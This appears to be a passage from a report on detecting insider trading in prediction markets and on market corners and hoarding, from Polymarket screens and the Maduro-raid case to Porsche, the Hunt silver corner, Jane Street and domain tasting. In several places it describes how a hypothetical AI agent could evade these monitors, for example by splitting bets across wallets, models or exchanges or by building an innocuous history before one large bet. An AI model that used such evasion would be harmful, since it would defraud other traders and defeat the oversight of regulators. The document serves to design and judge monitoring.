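Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately in each market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing else. The score combines five signals:

- the bet is large compared with other people's bets
- it is large compared with the same wallet's other bets
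- it makes a profit
- it comes shortly before the event
- nearly all the wallet's money in that market is on one side.

The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, and Mitts and Ofir estimate the traders' abnormal profit at about $143 million.

The leading example is the betting before the US-Israeli strike on Iran on February 28, 2026. Six newly created wallets bought "Yes" contracts in the hours before the strike, at prices as low as $0.10, and together made about $1.2 million. One of them, trading as Magamyman, made about $553,000. It placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike.

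Most of the flagged bets were far less dramatic. Spread over 210,718 pairs, $143 million comes to about $680 each.

The high win rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because profit is one of the five signals used to flag traders. Suppose 10,000 people with no special knowledge each buy a contract at $0.50, and half of them win. If a screen flags 15% of the winners and 5% of the losers, it flags 750 winners and 250 losers. The flagged traders then have a 75% win rate, although none of them had special knowledge. A win rate means little without the price, since someone who always buys at $0.70 should win about 70% of the time.

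Mitts and Ofir checked their result with a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see what chance would produce. The real win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above the shuffled results. But such a test removes the selection effect only if it recalculates the profit signal after every shuffle. The number of standard deviations also depends heavily on the sample size. With 210,718 independent pairs, a win rate 6 or 7 percentage points above chance would reach 60 standard deviations. And the pairs are not independent, because many wallets can win on the same strike.

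Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some flagged bets may be hedges or coincidences, but they call $143 million almost certainly a lower bound because the screen ignores sales, leaves out positions below $500 and misses traders who deliberately bet small. The figure is a lower bound only if the informed trades the screen misses are worth more than the uninformed ones it includes.

The screen would miss an agent that accumulated $20,000 of bets spread evenly over 41 wallets, because each wallet would hold less than the $500 minimum.

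The screen also does not try to separate insiders from good forecasters. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts points out that some traders built detailed county-by-county models of the 2024 US presidential election. He counts their results as non-public information, because the rest of the world did not have them, but considers them very different from knowing that the United States is about to bomb Iran. In the terms used here, the election modellers had a private forecast.

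### Skill, luck and new accounts

Roberto Gomez-Cram and colleagues tested whether successful Polymarket traders were skilled or just lucky. They replayed the trading histories of 1.72 million accounts 10,000 times each, keeping the events, sizes, prices and times the same but randomly choosing, for each event, whether the account had bought or sold. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of its replays. Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) compares their study with other methods, including his own.

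An account that has bet on only one event can't pass this test. It could have bet in only two directions, so a winner does just as well in about half of the replays. If every bet has the same possible gain and loss, an account must get at least five events right to pass, because the chance of guessing all five directions correctly is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Gomez-Cram and colleagues required at least ten events for their main analysis.

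The test classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled. That share proves little by itself, because a 5% threshold can class up to 5% of unskilled accounts as skilled. A random split of the events into two sets gave better evidence of skill, because 44% of the accounts classed as skilled in the first set were also classed as skilled in the second. Nechepurenko puts the corresponding figure for mutual fund managers at roughly 10%.

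Profit alone turned out to be a poor guide. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts were skilled, ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports.

The test measures only whether an account repeatedly chose the right side, so a skilled account may belong to an insider or to someone who reads basketball injury reports faster than everyone else. Sports accounted for 35% of the trading volume in the study, politics for 36% and cryptocurrency for 19%. An AI system that beat the market by reading public documents would pass the test, as would an official who bet on a dozen secret decisions.

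Gomez-Cram and colleagues used a separate rule to look for insiders who bet only once. It flags an account if its owner created it in the seven days before an event, traded only on that event, and stopped trading once the market had settled. The account must also have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758 and a mean of $15,013.

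These accounts' bets strongly predicted how the markets would settle, but they were bound to favor the right outcome because the rule accepts only accounts that made money.

Nechepurenko lists several innocent explanations for the same behaviour. A newcomer may join during a big news story, win one bet and lose interest. Some people open accounts to collect promotional bonuses, some run a bot for a single event, and some use a new account each time for privacy. Nobody has published a check of how many of the 1,950 were insiders.

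An agent could escape both tests by making small, ordinary bets for six months and then one very large bet on an event it foresees. Its account would be too old for the second rule to apply. In the skill test, the large bet would outweigh all the others, so the account would do about as well in half of its replays and look lucky.

### How far the price moved before the news

Nechepurenko's own method looks at prices instead of accounts. His leakage score measures how much of a market's total price movement happened before the public learned the news:

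Leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

Suppose a "Yes" contract opens at $0.20, reaches $0.50 just before the news, and pays $1. The price rose by $0.30 before the news and by $0.80 in total, so the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.38. A score of 0 means the price had not moved before the news, and a score of 1 means it had already reached its final value.

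A high score does not show that anyone had inside information. The price may have risen because newspapers reported troop movements, or because many people independently made good forecasts. The score also does not identify which wallets moved the price.

A low score is also inconclusive. Most documented cases involve contracts with a deadline, such as "Will the US strike Iran by April 30?" The price of such a contract tends to fall as days pass without the event, because less time remains for it to happen. Suppose a 30-day contract opens at $0.40 and the event has the same chance of happening each day until it does. After 20 quiet days, the chance of it happening in the last ten is 1 − 0.6^(1/3), or about 16%. If insiders then push the price from about $0.16 to $0.25 just before the event, the score is (0.25 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60, or −0.25, which is negative even though insiders were buying.

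Nechepurenko corrects for this by replacing the opening price in the numerator with the price that a steady decline would have produced. In the example, the corrected score is (0.25 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or about 0.16. The correction depends on a forecast of how the price should have fallen.

The method in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) could produce a score for only 88 of 12,708 real markets in which insiders might plausibly trade. Only 12 of those 88 kept roughly the same score after a slight shift in the assumed time of the news.

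The study's main weakness is how it dates events. An AI model searched news reports for the date of each event, and a second search, covering 50 markets, found the same exact date only 57.8% of the time, below Nechepurenko's target of 90%. For one contract, on whether US forces would enter Iran, the score was 0.11 when he used the date in news reports and −0.33 when he used a time shortly before the market settled.

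He also tried the method on 32 markets from publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading. Only one market qualified. It asked whether the SEC would approve a Bitcoin fund, and its score was 0.012. Many of the others did not qualify because their wording was vague about, for example, exactly when a leader is "out" or what counts as a "strike". The method therefore cannot score most of the contracts that insiders seem to favour.

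### Longshot bets in military markets

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, used a simpler measure. It defined a longshot bet as at least $2,500 that one wallet spends within an hour at an average price of $0.35 or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win no more than 35% of the time. They won 14% of the time across all of Polymarket's settled markets up to mid-March 2026, but 52% of the time in markets on military action.

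This figure is less vulnerable to selection than the 69.9% in the earlier study, because the definition uses only a bet's price and size, both visible when somebody places it. As a rough calculation, suppose informed bettors always win and everyone else wins 35% of the time, the most that the prices allow. A 52% win rate would then mean that about a quarter of the bets came from informed bettors.

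The estimate of a quarter could be much too high, because the bets are not independent. Before the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, traders placed 19 longshot bets on contracts for that Saturday, Sunday and Monday. All 19 won because of a single attack that Saturday. A few surprising attacks could therefore raise the win rate for the whole category, even if the bettors were guessing. Traders also copy each other, so one informed bet may lead to several more.

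The June case is nevertheless hard to dismiss as guesswork. Together, similar contracts for the Thursday and Friday, when no strike happened, attracted only one longshot bet on a strike. People merely reacting to rising tension would probably have bet on those days too. The eight wallets that placed the winning bets made a combined profit of $1.8 million.

Across military markets, winning longshot bets outnumbered losing ones during most of the 12 hours before a market closed. Some of the winning bets may have come from people who read the news quickly, since a market can stay open after the event.

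*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) sorts 12,355 wallets by their behaviour. It classes 556 of them as "Orcas", wallets that bet on only one or two types of market and win at least 75% of their longshot bets. According to the same group's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, 152 Orcas were active in military markets and had won more than $8 million. More than half of all Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account.

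Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders and bots had small losses. But the definition of an Orca selects wallets that win, so high returns are unavoidable. Some Orcas will have been lucky. If 1,000 wallets each place one longshot bet with a 14% chance of winning, about 140 will have a perfect record. The Orcas' early first bets are more informative because the definition doesn't require them, although a curious newcomer might also bet soon after joining.

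The group also found that high-volume traders and bots tended to follow Orcas into military markets before the June 2025 and February 2026 strikes. Some AI bots are built to look for possible insider trading and alert other traders. This suggests that outsiders can detect a useful signal before the event. Foreign governments can watch the same ledger, so a secret military plan could leak through the market.

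### The soldier charged over the Maduro raid

More labelled cases would make all these methods easier to judge. Nechepurenko estimates that about 14 labelled cases are needed to show that a detector which catches 70% of informed trading is better than chance.

The clearest case so far is Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier. US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3, 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke had been involved in planning the raid since about December 8. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account around December 26 and placed about 13 bets totaling $33,034. Each bet was that, by January 31, US forces would be in Venezuela, the United States would invade, Maduro would be out of power, or President Trump would invoke war powers. He allegedly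 made about $409,881 in profit.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

The bets alone would not prove what he knew. He staked $33,034 and received about $443,000 back, so the break-even probability for the whole set was about 7.5%. Someone without secret information who thought a raid had a 15% chance of happening would also have had reason to place them. The case rests on his access to the plans and on what he did afterwards. He allegedly moved most of the money through a foreign cryptocurrency vault, then asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

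The new-account rule appears to have flagged the indicted trader. Gomez-Cram and colleagues described three suspicious accounts that bet on Maduro's removal, and Nechepurenko reports that the largest account's profit matches the figure in the indictment to the dollar. But Gomez-Cram and colleagues used the Maduro bets to motivate the rule before applying it to everyone else, so this is not an independent test. Their skill test classed all three accounts as lucky. Nechepurenko could not compute his leakage score for any of the Venezuelan contracts in his list of documented cases.

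Mitts told Columbia Law School that Van Dyke was also unusually easy to identify because he used a personal email address. Mitts considers the case an exception and believes most informed trading is difficult or impossible to detect. Prosecutors have charged a few other people, including a Google engineer accused of betting on company information, and an Israeli civilian and a reservist accused of using wartime secrets. Traders who get caught may be the careless ones, so a method that finds them could still miss a careful agent.

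### What a monitor could have seen on January 2

Each of these methods relies at least partly on facts that nobody has until the event is over.

| Method | Visible before the event | Known only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five signals | Size of the bet, share of money on one side | Profit, time between the bet and the event |
| Skill test | Results of earlier bets | Result of this bet |
| New-account rule | Age of the account, number of events, amount traded | Profit, whether the account stops trading |
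| Leakage score | Opening price and price so far | Time of the news, final value |
| Longshot bets | Price and size | Whether the bet wins |

On the evening before the raid, a monitor at Polymarket could have seen a week-old account with about $33,000 in bets, all "Yes" and all tied to US action against Venezuela. A scenario-value check, which adds up contracts by event, would have shown that the account stood to receive more than $400,000 if the raid happened. The monitor could not have seen this from any single bet, since the bets averaged only about $2,500.

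But the monitor would also have flagged every newcomer who bet a large sum on the biggest story of the week. The 1,950 accounts in the earlier study all made money, so they can't be used to estimate how many similar accounts lost. If uninformed newcomers pay an average of $0.20 per contract, four of them lose for each one who wins. A rule without the profit condition could therefore flag several times as many accounts.

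The skill test is easier to use in advance, because an account's earlier results are known. It might be the most useful of the five for an AI agent that bets often from one account. A monitor could use the result to decide whether to watch the agent's new positions more closely, but could not tell from it whether the agent was forecasting well or using secret information.

Nechepurenko has designed a live detector that would combine unusual price movements with features such as a wallet's age, past bets and source of funds. As of May 2026, he had not trained or tested it.

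### What the exchanges check and where the law stops

The two largest exchanges operate under different rules. Kalshi's CFTC licence requires it to monitor trading and prevent fraud. Kalshi also now runs some of its checks before trades instead of after, including employment checks for selected markets, according to *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (Chepkova, 2026). An employment check might have stopped a soldier from betting on a raid. It would do less against an AI agent, because knowing the customer's employer does not reveal which documents the agent has read.

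Bets on Polymarket's international platform are public, but the platform does not require customers to identify themselves. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to trace the money behind suspicious wallets, but often reached an account that pools many people's funds. Only an authority with the power to demand records could trace the money further. Each exchange also sees only its own customers' bets, so an agent could split a position across exchanges to keep it small on each.

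In February 2026, the CFTC announced modest fines against a political candidate and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. The charges it filed against Van Dyke in April were its first for insider trading in event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026).

Mitts and Ofir identify three gaps in US law. The main insider-trading rules cover securities, such as shares, and contracts on wars or elections probably do not qualify. The CFTC's anti-fraud rule covers commodities and their derivatives, but it allows people to trade on commercial information they obtained lawfully, as long as they deceive nobody. Wire fraud requires that the information had commercial value to its owner, and a secret military plan may have none to the army even if a bettor could profit from it.

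Van Dyke's trial will test some of these limits. Three of the five charges rely on commodities and derivatives law, so it matters whether the contracts count as swaps, a type of derivative that this law covers. Prosecutors say they do, arguing that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic", as Tupikova (2026) reports in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*. The court has left the question for the trial, according to her later article, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026).

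Congress is considering a bill that would stop federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from betting on non-public information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that it would have prevented the cases they studied, since other laws already cover soldiers, and several of the suspected bettors were foreigners or had private information about a company or a celebrity. They prefer requiring platforms to monitor their users, setting stricter rules for the riskiest contracts, and holding traders liable when they break a duty of confidentiality. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective wants to ban the riskiest markets, because investigations take months and other traders can exploit a leak immediately.

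A liability rule based on confidentiality would not cover an agent that forecasts an event from public facts, because the agent has broken no confidence. The rule would apply more naturally if the agent had used a confidential notice from its firm's mailbox, but the duty of confidentiality would belong to the firm or its staff. To enforce the rule, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read before it placed the bet, and neither the public ledger nor the exchange's records would contain that information.

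## Market corners and hidden stakes

A buyer that controls most of a supply can do harm regardless of what it knew beforehand, so a monitor can look for that danger by checking holdings alone. The best-documented examples come from financial markets. In some, the position was secret, while in others the authorities already had records of it but took months to act.

### How a corner works

A corner works best against people who are obliged to buy. The usual victims are short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less before they have to return them. People who sell futures, which are contracts to deliver something on a set date at a set price, are also vulnerable.

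Suppose a company has 100 shares. One investor owns 90, other people own 10, and short sellers have to return 15. Even if everyone else sells, the short sellers must buy five shares from the investor, at whatever price the investor asks. In general, if *S* shares exist, the investor holds *H* and short sellers owe *D*, they must buy at least *D* − (*S* − *H*) from the investor. In a squeeze, which is milder than a corner like this one, supply is tight and a large holder profits without controlling nearly all of it.

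The investor then has to sell. Once the short sellers have paid, nobody else needs to buy shares at that price, and selling 90 shares would push the price down.

An agent with rights to 40 of a region's 50 generators would be in a weaker position than this investor, because nobody has promised to deliver a generator and many households can wait for the power to return. A hospital whose backup supply has failed can't wait, so it is more like a short seller.

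### Porsche's options on Volkswagen

The carmaker Porsche spent several years building a stake in Volkswagen, a much larger company. On Sunday, October 26, 2008, Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) disclosed that the company held 42.6% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5%. The German state of Lower Saxony owned about 20%, which left very little for anyone else.

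| Volkswagen ordinary shares | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Owned by Porsche | 42.6% |
| Covered by Porsche's cash-settled options | 31.5% |
| Owned by Lower Saxony | about 20% |
| Everyone else | about 6% |

A cash-settled option pays its holder the gain in the share price and gives no right to the shares themselves. But the banks that sold these options to Porsche would owe it large sums if the price rose, so they hedged by holding Volkswagen shares. Those shares were off the market too for as long as the banks kept their hedges. Short sellers owed about 12% of the company's shares, roughly twice what was left on the market. The actual shortage may have been smaller, because a bank does not always hold a share for every option it sells.

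Volkswagen's share price rose from about €210 on the Friday to more than €1,000 by the Tuesday. At the close that day, the company made up 27% of the DAX, Germany's main share index. Deutsche Börse (2008), which runs the index, announced that it would cut Volkswagen's weight to 10% from the following Monday.

Before the announcement, each bank knew which options it had sold, but only Porsche was certain to know the total. German rules did not require anyone to disclose cash-settled options, according to *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options*. Porsche described the options as hedges for later share purchases, though some commentators thought they were partly speculative. The options earned Porsche €6.83 billion of its €8.6 billion total profit in the 2007/08 financial year.

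Porsche revealed the position in a press release, and short sellers could then work out that they were trapped. Three days later, in *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (2008), Porsche blamed them for the surge and offered to settle options on up to 5% of the shares. If the banks sold the shares they had held against those options, the supply available to short sellers would rise from 6% to 11%.

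Prosecutors later charged Porsche's former chief executive and finance director with market manipulation, alleging that they had hidden the company's takeover plans earlier in 2008. A Stuttgart court acquitted both in 2016.

### LVMH's swaps on Hermès

The luxury group LVMH used a similar method to buy into a rival, Hermès, but did not cause a squeeze. It already owned just under 5% of Hermès, and French law required disclosure at 5%. In 2008 it bought equity swaps covering about another 12%. In an equity swap, a bank pays the buyer any rise in a share's price, and the buyer pays the bank any fall plus a financing charge. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, as Porsche's banks did.

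LVMH's swaps were due to settle in cash, so they did not count towards the 5% threshold. LVMH also spread them over several banks, with each bank's contract covering less than 5% of Hermès. Each bank could see only its own contract and investors could see only ordinary share trading, so none of them could tell that a competitor was assembling a stake.

In October 2010 LVMH and the banks agreed to settle the swaps in shares instead. LVMH then announced that it owned 14.2% of Hermès and would soon own 17.1%. Hermès's founding family held more than 70%, so LVMH had acquired over half of the remaining shares. As with Porsche, outsiders learned of the position when the company chose to disclose it. The French markets regulator fined LVMH €8 million in 2013, partly for not telling the public that it was preparing to take a stake.

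The change from cash to shares matters for a monitor because a claim that pays only money can still help its holder gain control of a supply, even if it looks harmless. If the seller has bought the underlying goods as a hedge, the holder is the obvious person to take them over.

### The Hunt brothers' silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brother William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, hid much less. During 1979 they and several partners bought silver futures and, unlike most speculators, demanded delivery of the metal. They held an estimated 100 million ounces. Silver rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to nearly $50 in January 1980.

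The CFTC and the exchanges already received reports on large futures positions, so they could see much of what the brothers held in the United States. They knew less about metal in foreign vaults and how closely the brothers and their partners were working together. The unusual demand for delivery was another warning. The authorities' main difficulty was deciding what to do.

On January 7, 1980, COMEX, the New York metals exchange, limited the number of silver contracts a speculator could hold. Two weeks later it allowed only trades that closed existing positions. The Hunt brothers complained that some members of the exchange's board had bet that the price would fall. It did fall, and because the Hunts had borrowed heavily to buy silver, their brokers demanded more money as security, which they could not pay. On March 27 silver dropped below $11, and a group of banks lent the Hunts about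 $1.1 billion to keep their failure from spreading.

Peru's state minerals company sued the Hunt brothers, and in 1988 a jury found that they had conspired to corner the silver market. That verdict makes silver the clearest labelled case of the four, but it came eight years after the price collapsed.

### India's allegations against Jane Street

In the most recent case, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, alleges that the US trading firm Jane Street built large positions in options and moved the prices of the underlying shares to make the options profitable. This case does not involve a corner. The firm would be like a buyer in the generator example who can cause the power cut.

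*SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), a circular from India's National Stock Exchange, reproduces the regulator's 105-page interim order. The order's main example is January 17, 2024, when options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, were about to expire. The index had opened sharply lower. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees (about $530 million) of the banks' shares and futures. It accounted for 15 to 25% of all buying in most of those shares.

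Over the same period Jane Street bought puts and sold calls, which added 321 billion rupees of exposure to a fall in the index, 7.3 times as much as it had bought in shares and futures. SEBI alleges that the share and futures purchases held the index up, making puts cheap and calls expensive. From 11:49 Jane Street sold nearly all of those shares and futures, which SEBI says pushed the index down again. The firm made 7.35 billion rupees on its options that day.

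Such a scheme was possible because the value of options traded that day, adjusted for their exposure to the index, was 353 times the value of the banks' shares traded. A trader could therefore influence the index by trading the shares and make a larger profit on the options.

SEBI describes the same pattern on 15 days. It says that on three other days, and on three more in May 2025, the firm traded heavily near the close to move the price at which its options would settle. SEBI put the total unlawful gain at 48.4 billion rupees, about $567 million at the time.

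Jane Street denies manipulation. In a letter to staff quoted by Business Standard, it called the trades "basic index arbitrage". If shares are cheap compared with the price that options imply, an arbitrageur buys the shares and takes the opposite position in options. The morning's trades went in the directions that arbitrage would require, but an arbitrageur would normally hold about as much on each side. That leaves 277 billion rupees of Jane Street's new exposure unexplained, unless the firm had offset it in a way that SEBI did not count. Most of the position therefore looks like a bet that the index would fall, which would be lawful if the firm had not moved the index to help the bet.

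The firm also disputes SEBI's measure of price impact, which it said "seems disconnected from actual market dynamics", according to Upstox, an Indian broker. That criticism has some merit. SEBI added up the differences in price between each trade and the one before. For ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about 990 rupees, it calculated that Jane Street had pushed the price up by 1,653 rupees and everyone else had pushed it down by 1,659, over a period when the price fell by about six.

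Such totals can grow even if the price stays the same overall. Suppose buyers offer 100 rupees and sellers ask 101. If Jane Street buys at 101, someone else sells at 100, and this happens a thousand times, the measure gives Jane Street an impact of 1,000 rupees. That total shows that the firm bought at the asking price instead of waiting for a lower one, but not how far it moved the market.

SEBI also cites the firm's losses as evidence. Over the 18 days it studied up to March 2025, Jane Street made 44.7 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on the shares and futures. SEBI says the losing trades make little sense unless their purpose was to move prices. But SEBI found most of those days by starting with the 30 when the firm's Bank Nifty options had earned the most. When two positions point in opposite directions, one tends to lose on the days the other does best, so the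 losses are weaker evidence than the mismatch in size and the repeated same-day reversals.

### Two surveillance reports and a lawsuit

Indian exchanges had recorded every one of these trades, but it was news reports about a lawsuit in April 2024 that drew SEBI's attention. Jane Street had accused a competitor, Millennium, of using a secret trading strategy, and a hearing revealed that the strategy concerned India.

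SEBI then linked the accounts of four companies using their financial statements and the janestreet.com addresses on their account forms. An Indian company had made the share trades, which regularly lost money and would have looked like poor trading on their own, while foreign affiliates held large positions in futures and options.

Even the combined records did not settle whether Jane Street had manipulated the market. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reports that the firm told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal about surveillance reports by the exchange and by a SEBI department, completed in November and December 2024. Jane Street said these reports had found no manipulation in a period that substantially overlapped with the one in the order. A new SEBI team reached a different provisional conclusion in February 2025.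 It had converted traders' options into equivalent amounts of shares and noticed that a few traders had by far the largest exposures on days when options expired.

The case remains unresolved. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that Jane Street deposited the disputed money and regained the right to trade in India, but had not resumed trading by October 2026. Jane Street's lawyer told the tribunal that the bank shares had risen when the firm was selling. According to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026), SEBI replied that it was still investigating and had brought no formal charges, and that the firm had never answered the interim order.

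The current appeal is only about access to documents. Jane Street wants full order records, including the identities of its counterparties. SEBI says these records are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion with the counterparties. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on October 21. A former official told Reuters, in an article carried by DealStreetAsia, that SEBI may have to prove "not just impact, but intent" if the dispute reaches a final ruling.

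### Corners from 1863 to 1980

Famous cases may be famous because they are unusual. In *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, Allen, Litov and Mei (2004) collected data by hand on well-known corners in shares and commodities from 1863 to 1980. They found that large investors and company insiders had enough market power to manipulate prices. Corners tended to make prices more volatile and to hurt the prices of other assets. A large investor's presence also made it extremely risky to bet against an inflated price.

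The Volkswagen case fits this description well. Porsche was a large investor with inside knowledge of its own plans, the price swung violently, and traders who thought the shares were overvalued lost heavily even though the price soon fell back. The silver case comes at the very end of the sample period. The LVMH and Jane Street cases differ because neither trapped people who had to buy, so the historical sample is of little use for estimating how common such cases are.

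The sample contains only corners that became well known, so it cannot be used to estimate how often accumulation succeeds or goes unnoticed. A trader who quietly bought a third of a supply and sold it for a modest profit would probably not be in it. In the published version, Allen and colleagues describe corners as prevalent in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Modern rules may have made them rarer or encouraged people to build positions in ways that are harder to recognise.

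### What reporting rules reveal

Large-trader reports give a regulator the most direct view of large positions. In US futures markets, brokers and clearing firms send the CFTC daily figures for every customer whose position exceeds a set size. These reports showed much of the Hunts' position, but they do not cover metal in a vault or most private contracts. In March 2022, for example, the London Metal Exchange did not know the full size of a bet against nickel by the Chinese company Tsingshan, which had made most of it privately through banks. The exchange later required weekly reports of such contracts. In the United States, separate reports on commodity swaps covered some private contracts until the CFTC ended the reports in July 2026.

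A position limit goes further by capping what a trader may hold. In 1981, after the silver crisis, the CFTC told exchanges to set limits for futures that did not already have them. India tightened its limits on index options in May 2025, shortly before the Jane Street order. An NSE procedure in force since October 2025 allows a net exposure of up to 50 billion rupees during the day and 15 billion at the end of the day. Jane Street's exposure reached 394 billion rupees on the morning of January 17, 2024, almost eight times the new daytime limit.

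A brief position could still escape detection. Exchanges must check the daytime limit at at least four random moments, according to RegAlert's *Framework for Intraday Position Limits Monitoring for Equity Index Derivatives* (2025). Four checks at independent, uniformly random times in a trading day of six and a quarter hours would miss a one-hour position about half the time. The limit also covers only options, so a monitor must compare option positions with the firm's share trades to spot the alleged scheme.

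These limits leave a bigger gap for cheap claims because of how they count options. India now multiplies each option by its delta, which is how much its price changes when the underlying price moves by one unit. An option that will probably expire worthless has a delta close to zero, so options on 20% of a company's shares with a delta of 0.05 would count as only 1%. If the event arrives and delta rises to nearly 1, the same options count as almost 20%. SEBI argues that delta measures risk better than the contracts' face value, and it does for small price moves, but scenario value would have counted the full position from the start.

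Disclosure rules for company stakes have the same weakness. France and Germany extended theirs to cash-settled derivatives in 2012, and a 2013 directive did the same across the European Union. Investors must now count these contracts along with their shares. Under these rules, LVMH would have crossed the 5% threshold almost as soon as it bought its first swap, and Porsche would have had to reveal its options well before October 2008. But the EU rule also weights cash-settled options by delta, so an investor could hold many cheap ones without reaching 5%. The United States has been more cautious. In 2023 the SEC decided against automatically treating holders of cash-settled derivatives as owners of the shares, and issued guidance instead.

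A trader can avoid all these thresholds by dividing a position among several buyers, so regulators add together the holdings of people who act in concert. The CFTC combines accounts that share an owner or a controller, and those whose holders have an express or implied agreement to trade together. SEBI likewise treated Jane Street's four companies as one group. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 SEBI accused two other related firms of using alternating futures trades to distort the prices of smaller companies' shares and profit from options.

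These tests depend on ownership, control or agreement, which may not exist between copies of one AI model working for different firms. If twenty copies each reserved two generators after reading the same notice, they would together hold 40 of the region's 50 without any agreement. None of these rules requires traders to report which model placed an order.

### Whether the power lasts

The cases give little support to the fear that an agent could turn control of a scarce supply into lasting power. The Hunt brothers lost their power within weeks of the exchange changing its rules, and went bankrupt later in the decade. The Hermès family responded to LVMH's stake by placing more than half of the company's shares in a holding company that would not sell them. LVMH distributed its stake to its own investors in 2014.

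Porsche is a partial exception. Its debts forced it to abandon the full takeover, and Volkswagen eventually bought its car business. But the holding company, Porsche SE, still owns just over half of Volkswagen's voting shares. Its lasting influence comes from shares it bought and kept, not from the squeeze, which was over in days. Contingent claims may therefore matter most as a way to raise money or gain time to acquire something more permanent.

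Exchanges have repeatedly intervened to stop corners. In 1923 Clarence Saunders, founder of the Piggly Wiggly grocery chain, cornered his company's shares. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them and gave short sellers extra time to find shares, and Saunders lost his fortune. On March 8, 2022, after nickel more than doubled to over $100,000 a tonne, the London Metal Exchange cancelled that day's nickel trades. Jane Street and others sued, but the English High Court upheld the exchange's decision.

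Governments can go further and take the goods. In March 2020, France requisitioned stocks of protective masks. In the United States, the FBI found about 192,000 medical-grade masks in a suspected hoard, and the government distributed them to health workers in New York and New Jersey. It paid the owner the fair market price from before the pandemic. A hoarder who is paid only that price loses the whole gain that scenario value measures.

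Suppliers may also break their promises. A rental yard that owes the agent a generator at $1,000 a week could rent it to a hospital for $6,000. If the contract limits compensation to a refund of the $200 fee, the yard gains $4,800 in the first week by defaulting. If a court would make it pay the agent's full loss of $5,000, it gains nothing, but the owner may still default to help a desperate customer now and risk a lawsuit next year.

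Accumulation can still hurt people before anyone intervenes. COMEX imposed its limits only after silver prices had been rising for months, and Deutsche Börse's cap was due to take effect six days after Volkswagen's shares passed €1,000. The London Metal Exchange acted within hours, but it had authority to cancel trades and only one market to close. In a power cut, a local authority would first have to discover that one firm held rights to most of the generators.

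## Deposits and reservations outside financial markets

Rental yards and most hotels, landowners and ticket sellers do not report their bookings to a regulator, so the seller, a competitor or a journalist usually has to notice when someone hoards claims in these markets. Past hoarding of domain names, electricity contracts, places in grid queues, land and concert tickets left enough records to show who noticed and what happened next.

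### Free trials of domain names

Until mid-2008, a company could register a domain name and return it within five days for a full refund, so each registration was a free option to keep the name. Speculators used this grace period for "domain tasting". They registered names in bulk, put advertisements on them, kept those that drew enough visitors and deleted the rest.

*The End of Domain Tasting*, a report by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, counts 17,668,750 deletions within the grace period in June 2008, nearly all in .com and .net. In July, ICANN began charging registrars, the companies that sell names, $0.20 for each deletion beyond a free allowance. Deletions fell by 84% that month, to 2,785,605. By April 2009, most operators had raised the charge to at least $6.75, and deletions had fallen to 58,218, 99.7% below the June total.

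A small charge could do this because each name was worth very little to the taster. Suppose one name in a hundred is worth $10 more than it costs to keep. Testing a name is then worth about ten cents on average, so it is profitable if deletion is free but not if deletion costs twenty cents. If one name in ten is that valuable, testing is worth about $1, and the larger charge is needed to stop it.

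Honest registrars paid little or nothing. Each month, a registrar could delete 50 names or 10% of its net new registrations, whichever was more, without charge. In ICANN's example, a registrar that registers 1,000 names and deletes 300 has 700 net registrations and 70 free deletions. Deleting the other 230 would cost $46 at the lower charge and $1,552.50 at the higher one. Registrars could also ask for an exemption in extraordinary circumstances.

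Detection was easy but did not stop the practice. *PDP*, a summary by the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for names such as .com, dates widespread concern to 2006 and 2007. An advisory committee asked for a study in spring 2007, and the charge came more than a year after that.

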